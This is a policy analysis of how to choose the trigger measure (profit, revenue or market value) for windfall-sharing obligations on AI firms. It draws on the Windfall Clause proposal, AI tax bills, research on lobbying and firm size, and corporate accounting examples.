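# Choosing the economic measure that triggers windfall-sharing obligations from AI gains

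## What a windfall-sharing obligation is and what its trigger does

A windfall-sharing obligation is a duty, by contract or by law, to hand over part of very large gains from artificial intelligence (AI). It takes effect only when a measure of a company's size (the trigger measure), such as annual profit, sales or stock market value, passes a stated level (the threshold), and nearly every company would owe nothing. The proposals respond to the worry that AI might let a handful of firms earn a larger share of the world's income than any firm has earned before, while many people lose the work they live on. Which companies end up paying, and how early, depends heavily on the trigger measure, because a company can be enormous by one measure and unremarkable by another.

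### From a ceiling on profit to a contract

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines far more capable than people. Bostrom suggested that a firm could adopt a "windfall clause", under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to humanity as a whole. Signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because managers and investors give little weight to such an unlikely outcome, but if many firms signed, everyone would have a claim on any windfall. Bostrom added a version for states, with the ceiling set as a share of world output rather than a fixed sum. If one country's output ever exceeded a very large fraction of the world's (90 percent was the example), the excess would go to everyone.

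Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the proposal but did little with it for a while, because they did not know whether company directors could lawfully promise to give away shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe, then an intern there, took up the legal question in the summer of 2018 and describes this history in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined a scheme in a short paper, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in detail in a long report. Both are titled *The Windfall Clause*.

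The Windfall Clause is a voluntary contract in which a firm promises to donate part of its profits for the common good if those profits ever become extreme. Firms sign it before any of them has a serious prospect of earning that much. As a rough guide, the 2020 report that proposed it treats profits as a windfall once they reach 1 percent of gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' annual output. In 2018 that was about $858 billion, nearly eight times the profit of Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company that year.

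O'Keefe and colleagues' answer to the legal question depends on the windfall being remote, which Bostrom had also noticed. They argue that American courts should judge a corporate promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. In their example, a firm has a 1 percent chance of owing about $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they calculate that the promise costs the firm $649 million today, compared with the $414 million in cash that the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away (all in 2010 dollars). Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay; the more usual division by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a firm with such prospects. The argument works only if the threshold is distant, because the promise is no longer cheap once a firm can see the windfall coming. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a firm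 to be less willing to sign.

By 2026 legislators and policy researchers were also proposing laws to require the sharing that the Windfall Clause left voluntary. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments, including a tax on AI revenue, a windfall profits tax and public ownership of AI companies. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, companies would pay a tax in shares, which a public fund would hold (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Other bills are narrower, such as Representative Greg Casar's, which would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts (Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). O'Keefe and colleagues did not object to taxation and granted that it often has more democratic legitimacy than a private contract, but they preferred the contract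 partly because a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that levied it. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate has jumped to the choice of tax before anyone has settled what lawmakers want to achieve, a complaint that also applies to the choice of trigger measure.

### Trigger, threshold, base and rate

Every scheme of this kind, voluntary or statutory, needs a trigger measure, a threshold, a base, and a rate. The trigger measure is the quantity that determines whether a firm owes anything, and the threshold is the level of that quantity at which the obligation starts. The amount owed is calculated by applying the rate to the base, which can be a different quantity from the trigger measure. People often confuse the two because they are the same in a familiar income tax.

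An invented firm will show the difference. Here are its accounts for one year.

| Item | Amount | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: all sales in the year, before any costs | $100 billion | Flow |
| Costs: wages, computing, research, interest and so on | $70 billion | Flow |
| Profit: revenue minus costs, before income taxes | $30 billion | Flow |
| Market value on 31 December: 2 billion shares at $300 each | $600 billion | Stock |

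Revenue (usually called "gross receipts" in American law) and profit are flows, which accumulate over a period, so a figure for either is meaningful only if the period is known, such as a quarter or a year. Market value is a stock in the economist's sense, an amount measured at one moment, and it can differ considerably from one day to the next. For a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange, the closest equivalent is its latest valuation, usually the price per share that investors paid in the last funding round multiplied by the number of shares. Profit here means consolidated profit, which combines the accounts of the parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, so that the firm cannot reduce the figure by moving earnings between them.

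Now suppose a rule under which any firm with annual revenue above $80 billion must pay 10 percent of its profit. The trigger measure is revenue, the threshold is $80 billion, the base is profit and the rate is 10 percent. The invented firm has passed the threshold and owes $3 billion. Next year it sells just as much but spends an extra $30 billion on research. Its revenue is still $100 billion, so the obligation still applies, but its profit is zero and 10 percent of zero is nothing. Had the rule set the base at market value and the rate at 1 percent, the firm would have owed $6 billion in the first year, and at an unchanged share price it would owe $6 billion again in the second, profit or no profit. (The share price might even rise, if investors like the research.)

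Sanders's bill separates the trigger from the payment. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, AI-related gross receipts above $200 million trigger a tax that the company pays in stock.

A base and a trigger measure need different kinds of accuracy. A base has to be accurate over its whole range, because a 5 percent error in the base produces a 5 percent error in the payment. A trigger measure has to be accurate only near the threshold, where a 5 percent error may decide whether a firm owes billions or nothing. The same error makes no difference for a firm far above or below the threshold. A base can also fail because nobody can define its units. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one speaker raises this problem about taxes on tokens, the small chunks of text that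 language models process, which a firm can split and rearrange without limit.

How much more a firm owes when it barely crosses a threshold depends on whether the threshold is a notch or a kink. At a notch, the total amount owed jumps. If a firm owes nothing on a profit of $50 billion, but 10 percent of its entire profit once it earns a dollar more, that dollar costs it $5 billion. At a kink, only the rate on further gains rises, so the total grows without a jump. If the 10 percent applies only to profit above $50 billion, the extra dollar costs the firm ten cents.

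O'Keefe and colleagues chose kinks, using a schedule of brackets like those of an income tax. This was easy because profit was both their trigger and their base. When the trigger and base differ, a notch is the natural result. The invented rule above has one at $80 billion of revenue, where a firm jumps from owing nothing to owing a tenth of its profit. A drafter can remove the notch only by letting the rate start at zero and rise with revenue, which makes the rule harder to follow.

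### Six tests for a measure

The 2020 report lists six desirable features of the formula that determines what a firm owes: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness. Each can be turned into a test for a trigger measure, although O'Keefe and colleagues wrote them for the whole formula and some seem at first to concern only the rate or the threshold.

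Transparency means that it is easy to tell whether a firm has met its obligations. This avoids costly disputes, and courts can more easily enforce a contract with clear terms. A figure is more transparent if an outsider can read it from existing sources, such as audited accounts or a stock exchange's closing prices. It is less transparent if the firm must calculate it specially for the scheme, using its own methods.

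Incentive alignment means that a firm should always be better off earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms will hold their profits down artificially, for instance through unnecessary capital spending, and note that a sharp jump in the total owed gives a firm a clear motive to stay just below it. Smoothing the threshold helps, but the choice of measure also matters, because lowering one figure may hurt a firm far more than lowering another. A firm may be able to lower its profit just by spending more, perhaps on things it would like to have anyway, whereas it has to turn customers away to lower its revenue.

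A windfall-sharing obligation is adequate if it raises enough money to make a real difference to the problems that motivate it, such as lost jobs and extreme inequality. This depends on the trigger as well as the rate, because even a high rate raises nothing if the trigger is never met. Suppose a firm displaces millions of workers and puts everything it earns into growth. If the trigger is profit, the firm may owe nothing for years, and those could be the years when people most need the money.

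Pre-windfall commitment requires firms to pay small sums well before they reach a windfall. The report gives two good reasons for this: early payments get firms and recipients used to the process while little is at stake, and under contract law they are evidence that the firm meant to be bound. The report also assumes that profits are unlikely to jump from very little to windfall levels. That is plausible for a mature company, but less so for one that runs at a loss while it grows and then stops spending. Pre-windfall commitment therefore needs a measure that rises through the lower levels slowly enough to leave time for practice.

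The competitiveness criterion is that a firm under the obligation should still be able to invest and should not fall behind rivals that are free of it. A voluntary contract makes little sense without this, because public-spirited firms would sign and lose ground to the others. A statute binds all the firms in its reach, which eases the problem at home but not abroad. A measure does well on competitiveness if the firms it identifies can afford to pay. A trigger that applies to a powerful firm before it has any profit therefore scores well on adequacy but badly on competitiveness, and no drafting can entirely remove that conflict.

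O'Keefe and colleagues judge that their profit-based formula meets the six requirements at least roughly. But in the report they also call a version based on market value especially promising, and O'Keefe leans towards that version in the Future of Life Institute interview.

### Why a share of gross world product

Scale-sensitivity, which the 2019 paper calls elasticity, requires the amount owed to depend on the size of the world economy at the time. The Windfall Clause therefore sets its threshold as a percentage of gross world product (GWP), whereas Bostrom had named a sum.

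A threshold set as a fixed sum shrinks relative to the world economy as the economy grows. A trillion dollars was about 1.2 percent of gross world product (GWP) in 2018. An OECD projection, which O'Keefe and colleagues use in their example, puts GWP at $268 trillion in 2060 at 2010 prices, and a trillion of those dollars would be less than 0.4 percent of it. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would not prevent this decline, because the projection already excludes inflation and the decline comes from real growth. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, a fixed real threshold halves as a share of GWP in about 23 years. At 10 percent a year, it does so in a little over seven. An AI boom that produced enormous firms might well produce unusually fast growth too, so the threshold would shrink fastest in the situation the scheme is designed for.

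There is still a case for the fixed sum. Using a share of GWP assumes that a firm's size relative to everyone else is what matters. That seems right if the aim is to limit power, but less obviously so if the aim is to pay for basic needs. The cost of feeding and housing a person does not double when the world economy doubles, and one might welcome more firms reaching the threshold as the world gets richer.

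Setting the threshold as a share of GWP also creates some practical difficulties. Statisticians estimate GWP and later revise it, so O'Keefe and colleagues would name a body, such as the World Bank, whose figure counts. The scheme must also fix a conversion method, because GWP is larger at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, than at market exchange rates. And in a world recession 1 percent of GWP is a smaller sum, so a firm could cross the threshold even if its profits only held steady.

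Finally, the percentage means something different for each measure. Apart from some accounting items, profit is part of the income counted in GWP, so a firm's profit divided by GWP is close to a true share. Revenue divided by GWP is not, because GWP counts only the value each firm adds, while revenue also includes what the firm pays its suppliers. The revenues of all the world's firms therefore add up to much more than GWP. The 2020 report states that a firm with profits of 10 percent of GWP and a profit margin of 20 percent would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world. This is wrong, because the firm's revenue would equal half of GWP, which is much less than half of the world's revenue. Market value fits worst, because dividing a stock by a flow gives a length of time. For example, $600 billion divided by the GWP of 2018 is about two and a half days of world output. A threshold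 for market value would more naturally be a share of another stock, such as the combined value of all listed companies.

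## Deciding what the measure should detect: economic and political power

Profit, revenue and market value single out different companies, and the right choice among them depends on what the obligation is for. The purposes that O'Keefe and colleagues gave the Windfall Clause mostly concern money, such as easing job loss and inequality and spending the windfall where it does more good. Supporters of AI taxes often also want to check concentrations of economic and political power, and Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes for this. That purpose may need a different measure, because a company can have no money to spare and still be very powerful.

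### What "power" could mean

If the purpose is to raise money, the measure should detect a firm's ability to pay, meaning how much it could hand over in a year without borrowing or cutting its investment. Profit is the natural guide, but it is imperfect. A firm can report a profit while its customers still owe it the cash, and a firm that pays in newly issued shares needs no cash, so its ability to pay depends on what the shares are worth.

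Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost. Economists usually express it as a markup, which is the price divided by the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Revenue measures it poorly, because a supermarket chain can have enormous sales but almost no freedom to raise prices. Profit is a better measure, but it is misleading for companies that spend heavily on research. Suppose the invented firm spends $40 billion serving customers who pay it $100 billion. On average, it charges two and a half times what it costs to supply them. The extra research spending that eliminated its profit in the second year did not change its prices or its market power.

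A third possibility is command over resources, meaning how much labour, computing, energy and capital a firm can direct. The closest figure in its accounts is total spending, which hardly anyone proposes as a trigger. Revenue understates this command when investors fund part of a firm's spending. Profit is worse, because it falls as such a firm spends more. Market value at least tends to rise with command over resources, since a firm with highly priced shares can sell some to raise money or use them to buy other companies.

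Political influence is the ability to change what governments do. A firm can pay lobbyists to press its case with legislators and officials, and the firm or its owners can donate to election campaigns. A firm can also have influence without spending anything if a government depends on it for jobs, tax revenue or software for its armed forces. This dependence may well matter most for the largest AI companies, but no public register records it. Most of the research is about lobbying, because a 1995 law requires American lobbyists to disclose their clients and fees.

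### How closely lobbying follows size

The economist Luigi Zingales argues in a 2017 article, *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, that the more market power firms have, the more they can gain political power and the more they need it. The result could be a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that controlled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power brings in more money.

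*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006, measuring size mainly by sales and employment. Only 10 percent of them lobbied at any time in those years. The average firm that lobbied had about four times the sales of the average firm that did not, so size is a reasonable guide to whether a firm lobbies. It is a much weaker guide to how much a firm spends on lobbying. The correlation between sales and lobbying expenditure was 0.28, so differences in sales account for about 8 percent of the variation in spending. The correlation between employment and lobbying expenditure was 0.19.

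Kerr and colleagues also found that a firm that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next. They attribute this to the cost of getting started, since a firm must find lobbyists, teach them its business and build relationships with politicians. When the limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers fell sharply in 2004, firms that already lobbied shifted their efforts to the issue, but firms that did not lobby didn't start, even if they relied heavily on the visas. Political activity therefore tends to start abruptly and then persist, so a trigger measure that fluctuates from year to year, as profit does, will track it poorly.

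*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) uses the largest data set, which matches nearly a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 to the accounts of listed companies. It finds that lobbying spending rises with revenue, its main measure of firm size, but less than proportionally. Among firms in the same sector, 1 percent more revenue goes with 0.49 percent more lobbying. When each firm is compared with itself in other years, the figure is 0.70 percent. A firm with twice the revenue of another in its sector would therefore spend about 40 percent more on lobbying, and a firm that doubled its own revenue would spend about 60 percent more.

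On average, only 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent the most on lobbying. A revenue threshold that selected only those 100 companies would therefore have missed most of the leading corporate lobbyists. Apple and Twitter showed little interest in lobbying throughout the period, while Amazon, Google and Facebook lobbied little at first but became some of the heaviest lobbyists.

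McCarty and Shahshahani repeated the analysis with five other measures, including pre-tax income, and got substantially the same results. I would not conclude from this that profit and revenue are equally good guides to the influence of AI companies. The calculation uses logarithms, and a loss has no logarithm, so firms without profits must be dropped or treated specially. The data also leave out companies not listed on a stock exchange.

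Some of the correlation must run the other way, from lobbying to size. Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, isolate this effect using political connections that firms gain by chance when a politician whose district is near their headquarters joins an important committee. They find that 10 percent more lobbying leads to 3 percent more revenue.

These estimates can be combined to roughly calculate the size of the Medici circle. Suppose a 10 percent rise in revenue leads a firm to lobby 7 percent more. The extra lobbying raises revenue by about 2 percent, which pays for another, smaller round. In total, revenue grows by a little under 13 percent, or just under 12 percent with the lower estimate of 0.49. On these numbers, the circle is real but fades quickly. The calculation exaggerates the circle by treating McCarty and Shahshahani's correlation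 as entirely an effect of revenue. But it also counts only revenue as a benefit, and a firm that lobbies to stop a law may gain a great deal without selling more.

None of this research uses market value as its main measure of size. The closest evidence is a study of individuals by Adam Bonica and Howard Rosenthal, cited by McCarty and Shahshahani. It found that campaign contributions by the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, rose roughly in proportion to wealth. When the study tracked the same people over time, a 1 percent rise in wealth went with a rise of only about 0.6 percent in contributions. Technology founders' wealth is largely in shares of their own companies. A rise in a firm's market value may therefore lead its owners to give more to political campaigns, and that money would not appear in the firm's accounts.

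### Whether market power adds anything to size

A trigger based on size alone may not be enough, because large firms without competitors may be more politically active than large firms in competitive markets. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, argue that when rival firms win a favour from a regulator, such as a tariff on imports, they compete away part of the benefit by lowering their prices. After a merger they keep more of the benefit, so lobbying is more profitable.

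Their simplest model has two identical firms with a marginal cost of 1, facing the demand curve P = A + R − Q, where P is the price, Q the quantity sold, A the size of the market and R the effect of favourable regulation. If the firms compete, each earns a²/9, or 2a²/9 together, where a = A + R − 1. If they merge, the single firm earns a²/4. A small increase in R is worth 4a/9 to the two competitors combined and a/2 to the merged firm, 12.5 percent more. The difference comes only from the loss of competition, since the market is the same size in both cases.

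To test the idea, Cowgill and colleagues studied about 15,000 American companies from 1999 to 2017. If two firms merged, the researchers added their lobbying together in every half-year, both before and after the merger, so that combining two budgets would not itself register as an increase. They also held revenue constant to look for an effect beyond that of size.

The main difficulty is that firms choose when to merge, and something else happening at the same time might cause them to lobby more. One method compares lobbying spending before and after each merger, controlling for industry trends and the election calendar, and gives an increase of about $140,000 a year. The other uses the fact that mergers come in waves that reach different industries at different times. It predicts how many mergers a firm would make from the industries in which it earned its revenue at the start, and uses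 only the predicted number to estimate the effect. This gives an increase of about $300,000 a year. Across both methods, the increase is about 15 to 35 percent of merging firms' average spending. It is larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. The effect on campaign contributions is small and often indistinguishable from zero. Spending by the industry's trade associations also rises.

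McCarty and Shahshahani are more sceptical. They find no sign that lobbying is more concentrated in sectors where a few firms dominate (if anything it is less), and lobbying by a sector's four largest firms responds to extra revenue just as other firms' lobbying does. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because McCarty and Shahshahani compare very broad sectors and lack the data to include several, among them manufacturing and retail. Cowgill and colleagues follow the same companies through a sudden change in competition, which seems to me the better way to find out whether market power matters. But the amounts they find are small, at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year for the average merger. They would justify giving market power some extra weight in a composite index, but hardly a separate trigger.

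Any threshold on a consolidated figure already reacts crudely to mergers. Two firms with $50 billion in revenue each are below an $80 billion threshold but exceed it when they combine.

### AI companies in Washington

Almost all of this evidence predates the AI boom. Ramzanali describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unprofitable and therefore paying no federal corporate income tax. If political power required profits, these companies should be politically weak.

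In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). They broke those records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and only the largest technology companies outspent it (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). A few years earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had hardly any presence in Washington.

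Sources differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic now spend more on lobbying than profitable firms do. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts Anthropic by itself ahead of Nvidia in the second quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined figure for the three companies of about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23 percent on the second and 61 percent on a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. If OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for $3.17 million of it, Nvidia spent about $2.9 million, well above Anthropic's figure. The two counts must use different definitions, perhaps because one adds the fees of outside lobbying firms separately. On either count, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no profits, are spending on a similar scale to Nvidia, one of the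 most profitable companies in the world.

They are still well behind Meta, which spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune (2026)) and $5.9 million in the third, the most of any large technology company (Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Spending among the profitable giants does not follow size either. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million, Apple $2.5 million and Microsoft $2 million (Axios (2025), in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Meta had the lowest revenue of the five, but its business depends heavily on rules about privacy, content and children's safety online.

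A company that can raise billions from investors can also afford to spend $2 million a quarter on lobbying whether or not it makes a profit, so there was never much reason to expect only profitable companies to lobby. The sums at stake are far larger. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of these, such as faster write-offs for equipment, are open to any firm that invests, so the total doesn't measure what the five companies gained by lobbying, but it gives an idea of what they could lose if Congress changed the rules.

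Company lobbying reports cover only part of the money spent to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington's lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put spending in the wider fight over AI rules at "hundreds of millions of dollars" by May 2026. Some of the rest goes to election campaigns, including through super PACs, political groups that may accept unlimited sums from companies and rich individuals. The merger study found that firms spend far more on lobbying than on campaigns, but it counted campaign money only from traditional corporate committees, which have to raise it from voluntary individual donations, so the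 finding may not hold for AI.

Spending is an awkward measure of influence. A firm may spend more because it is in political trouble. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Project On Government Oversight that companies are spending so much because the public wants regulation. A firm without organised opponents, on the other hand, may get what it wants while spending very little. McCarty and Shahshahani suggest this explanation for American agriculture, where few groups lobby and total spending is the lowest of any sector. AI companies also want different things, and some favour more oversight, so part of their spending cancels out.

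The figures show that a profit trigger would miss politically active companies while Congress is writing the rules. It is less clear whether revenue or market value would rank companies correctly by influence. Still, market value has the advantage that it can be high before a young company has profits or large sales.

### Whether paying changes who has power

Even if the measure works and a powerful company pays, the company may remain just as powerful. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make this objection to the Windfall Clause. The clause redistributes money only once a firm has become extraordinarily rich. By then, they argue, the firm may be strong enough to overturn, evade or ignore the commitment. Predistribution instead tries to prevent unequal outcomes, for instance by giving more people a stake in AI companies,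 sharing computing resources, or steering AI towards tools that help workers rather than replace them.

They illustrate this with a firm whose profits equal 10 percent of gross world product (GWP), and mistakenly say that it would donate only about 1.81 percent of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule takes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent. The firm would therefore owe 1.81 percent of GWP, which is about 18 percent of its profits and more than most countries produce in a year. The objection still holds, because the firm would keep the other 82 percent and all of its votes, computers and political connections.

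Huang and Manning also doubt that any AI company would reach 1 percent of GWP, because they expect governments to break it up or nationalise it long before then. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4 percent of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the United States broke it up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company, which had its own armies. This expectation conflicts with their fear that such a firm could ignore its obligations, since a state able to nationalise a company can presumably make it honour a contract. But both arguments are reasons to act early, while the company is still weak enough to be held to its promises, by using a lower threshold or a measure such as market value that tends to rise before profit does.

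Changing the trigger cannot resolve the complaint that paying out money leaves control where it was, but changing the form of payment might. If a firm pays in voting shares (Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of cash), the recipient gains some control. How much depends on the existing share structure. If a company's founder holds 100 million shares with ten votes each and other investors hold 900 million with one vote each, the founder has 53 percent of the votes. If the company then issues 200 million one-vote shares to a public fund, the fund owns a sixth of the company but has less than a tenth of the votes. The founder's share of the votes still drops to 48 percent, so the other shareholders can outvote the founder if they act together.

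Non-voting shares would spread the wealth but leave the founder in charge. Adding votes creates a different danger, because a government whose fund relies on a company's share price has a reason to treat the company leniently. Public ownership could worsen this dependence, described earlier, unless someone independent of the government votes the shares.

A cap works differently because shareholders would keep nothing above a fixed level of profit, as under Bostrom's original ceiling. A favourable regulation would be worth nothing to them beyond that level, so they would have less reason to pay for lobbying, and their fortunes would stop growing as a source of campaign money. An ordinary sharing rate has a weaker effect of the same kind. A 20 percent rate, for example, takes away a fifth of the gain from any political favour. But managers would still run the company, and they might value its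 influence for its own sake. A drafter who aims to limit control would do better with voting shares, or with limits on mergers and size, and should treat the money as a separate matter.

The ratings below apply only to the trigger. They show how well a high value of each measure identifies firms that are strong in the given sense. The ratings for a composite index assume that the drafter has chosen indicators that suit the aim.

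| Measure | Ability to pay | Market power | Command over resources | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Good: shows what is left after costs, though not always in cash | Fair: high profits often come from high markups, but research spending can hide them | Poor: falls as the firm spends more | Poor for AI: misses active companies that make losses |
| Revenue | Poor: ignores costs | Poor: high sales can go with thin margins | Fair: misses spending that investors pay for | Fair: lobbying rises with revenue, but the match among the largest firms is loose |
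| Market value | Fair: good if the firm pays in shares, less so in cash | Fair: reflects expected pricing power mixed with other hopes | Good: lets a firm raise capital and buy others | Fair: includes loss-making firms and owners' wealth, but has little direct research behind it |
| Composite index | Fair: adds little to profit alone | Good: can include markups and market shares | Good: can include spending and computing | Fair: can include lobbying and government contracts, but firms can lobby through trade associations, and spending is not influence |

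## Profit as the trigger

Profit is a better measure of a firm's ability to pay than of its power, so the case for using it as the trigger is strongest when the obligation is meant to raise money. The Windfall Clause uses profit both to trigger the obligation and to calculate its size, so any dispute about what counts as profit also concerns how much the firm owes.

### The Windfall Clause's schedule

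O'Keefe and colleagues divide a firm's annual profit into four brackets and charge a higher rate in each successive bracket. They offer the schedule as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit in this bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
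| 10 to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

In the first example, a firm's profit equals 2 percent of GWP. The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of GWP. It owes 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, which comes to 0.009 percent of GWP, and 20 percent on the rest, which adds 0.2 percent of GWP. The total is 0.209 percent of GWP, or a little over 10 percent of the firm's profit.

The $488 billion a year in the legal argument comes from the second example. A firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion at 2010 prices. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit.

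A firm whose profit is p percent of GWP, where p is between 1 and 10, owes a share of that profit equal to 0.2 − 0.191/p. The share rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and stays below 20 percent.

The obligation starts at 0.1 percent of GWP but is deliberately very light until profit reaches 1 percent. A firm that earned exactly 1 percent of GWP in 2018, about $858 billion, would have owed only $7.7 billion. The 1 percent rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, while the 20 percent rate is slightly below the usual rate of corporate income tax. In 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the second bracket; Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profit would have reached the third bracket.

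### Four definitions of profit

Companies report several figures that people call profit, and each allows for different costs.

| Definition | What the firm has deducted | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | The costs of running the business: wages, computing, research, stock pay and the yearly wear on equipment | Ignores interest, so a firm deep in debt can look able to pay |
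| Pre-tax profit | Operating costs and interest, with gains and losses on investments added in | Can swing when the firm revalues notes or shares |
| Net profit | All of these, and income taxes | Changes when tax law changes |
| Taxable profit | Whatever the tax code allows | Legislators can shrink it without any change in the business |

The Windfall Clause uses pre-tax profit, which can differ greatly from operating profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the difference between the two losses was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises, those shares are worth more, and the company may have to record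 the increase as a loss. Anthropic's net loss was therefore largely a result of its rise in value. The charge is deducted before income taxes, so it distorts pre-tax profit as well.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. This was 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.6 billion. The donation charges were $2 billion, which implies that stock pay was roughly $1.1 billion. In the same three months, the company made $2.6 billion, lost $0.6 billion or lost $23.3 billion, depending on the definition of profit.

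A drafter should be wary of the adjusted figure because the company chooses what to leave out. If donation charges lower a firm's measured profit, a generous firm may stay below the threshold for longer. The scheme must also specify whether such gifts count towards what the firm owes.

Net profit is no safer as a trigger. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of $21.8 billion but a net profit of $26.8 billion, because a change in the tax rules had given it a benefit of $8 billion. A firm should not cross a windfall threshold because of a tax change.

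Pre-tax profit, excluding gains and losses from revaluing notes and shares, is probably the best of these for a trigger. It still counts interest, which matters for companies that borrow to build data centres, and auditors have already checked every figure that goes into it. On this definition, Anthropic's result for the quarter would have been close to its operating loss, unless interest was large.

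### How firms lower their profit or move it

Research spending lowers reported profit fastest. Gravelle (2023) explains in *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, a report for Congress, that American accounting rules require a firm to deduct research costs as it incurs them. Meta spent $17.7 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, 46 percent more than a year earlier, and deducted all of it from that quarter's profit.

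A firm instead deducts the cost of buildings and chips over the years it expects to use them, a yearly charge called depreciation. Meta bought $19 billion of property and equipment in the same quarter but recorded only $6 billion of depreciation. If it had deducted the full $19 billion at once, its pre-tax profit would have been about $8.8 billion instead of $21.8 billion. A firm that spends its income on data centres therefore reaches a profit trigger sooner than one that spends it on research.

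Managers have some freedom over reported profit because they estimate how long equipment will last. A firm that buys $50 billion of chips deducts $10 billion a year if it expects to use them for five years, or $16.7 billion a year if it expects to use them for three. Either estimate might be defensible when technology changes quickly. But shareholders read the same accounts and may be disappointed by low profits, which discourages managers from understating them.

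Companies can deduct the cost of investments far faster under tax law than in their accounts. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US tax law of July 2025, restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of some investments, including technology and equipment, in the first year of use. *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says* (2025), from Senator Warren's office, cites an estimate that companies would claim $16 billion in tax breaks for purchases made before the law passed.

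A firm that deducts the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase has nothing left to deduct for it later, so in principle only the timing changes. But if the firm's equipment spending keeps growing, its tax deductions exceed its depreciation every year. Suppose that spending rises by 30 percent a year and the firm's accounts spread each purchase over five years, starting with the year of purchase. Depreciation in any year is then about 63 percent of that year's spending, while the tax deduction is 100 percent. The gap grows in dollars for as long as the growth continues.

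Stock pay also lowers profit, although it uses no cash. Meta's came to $6 billion in the first quarter, equal to 28 percent of its pre-tax profit. It is a cost to existing owners because new shares dilute their stakes. Here too, companies can often deduct more for tax than they record as an expense in their accounts. Under American rules, the expense generally depends on the award's value when the company grants it, while the tax deduction depends on its value when the employee collects it, so AI companies whose share prices have soared benefit most. For example, an award worth $1 billion when granted and $3 billion when collected produces a tax deduction three times as large as the expense in the accounts.

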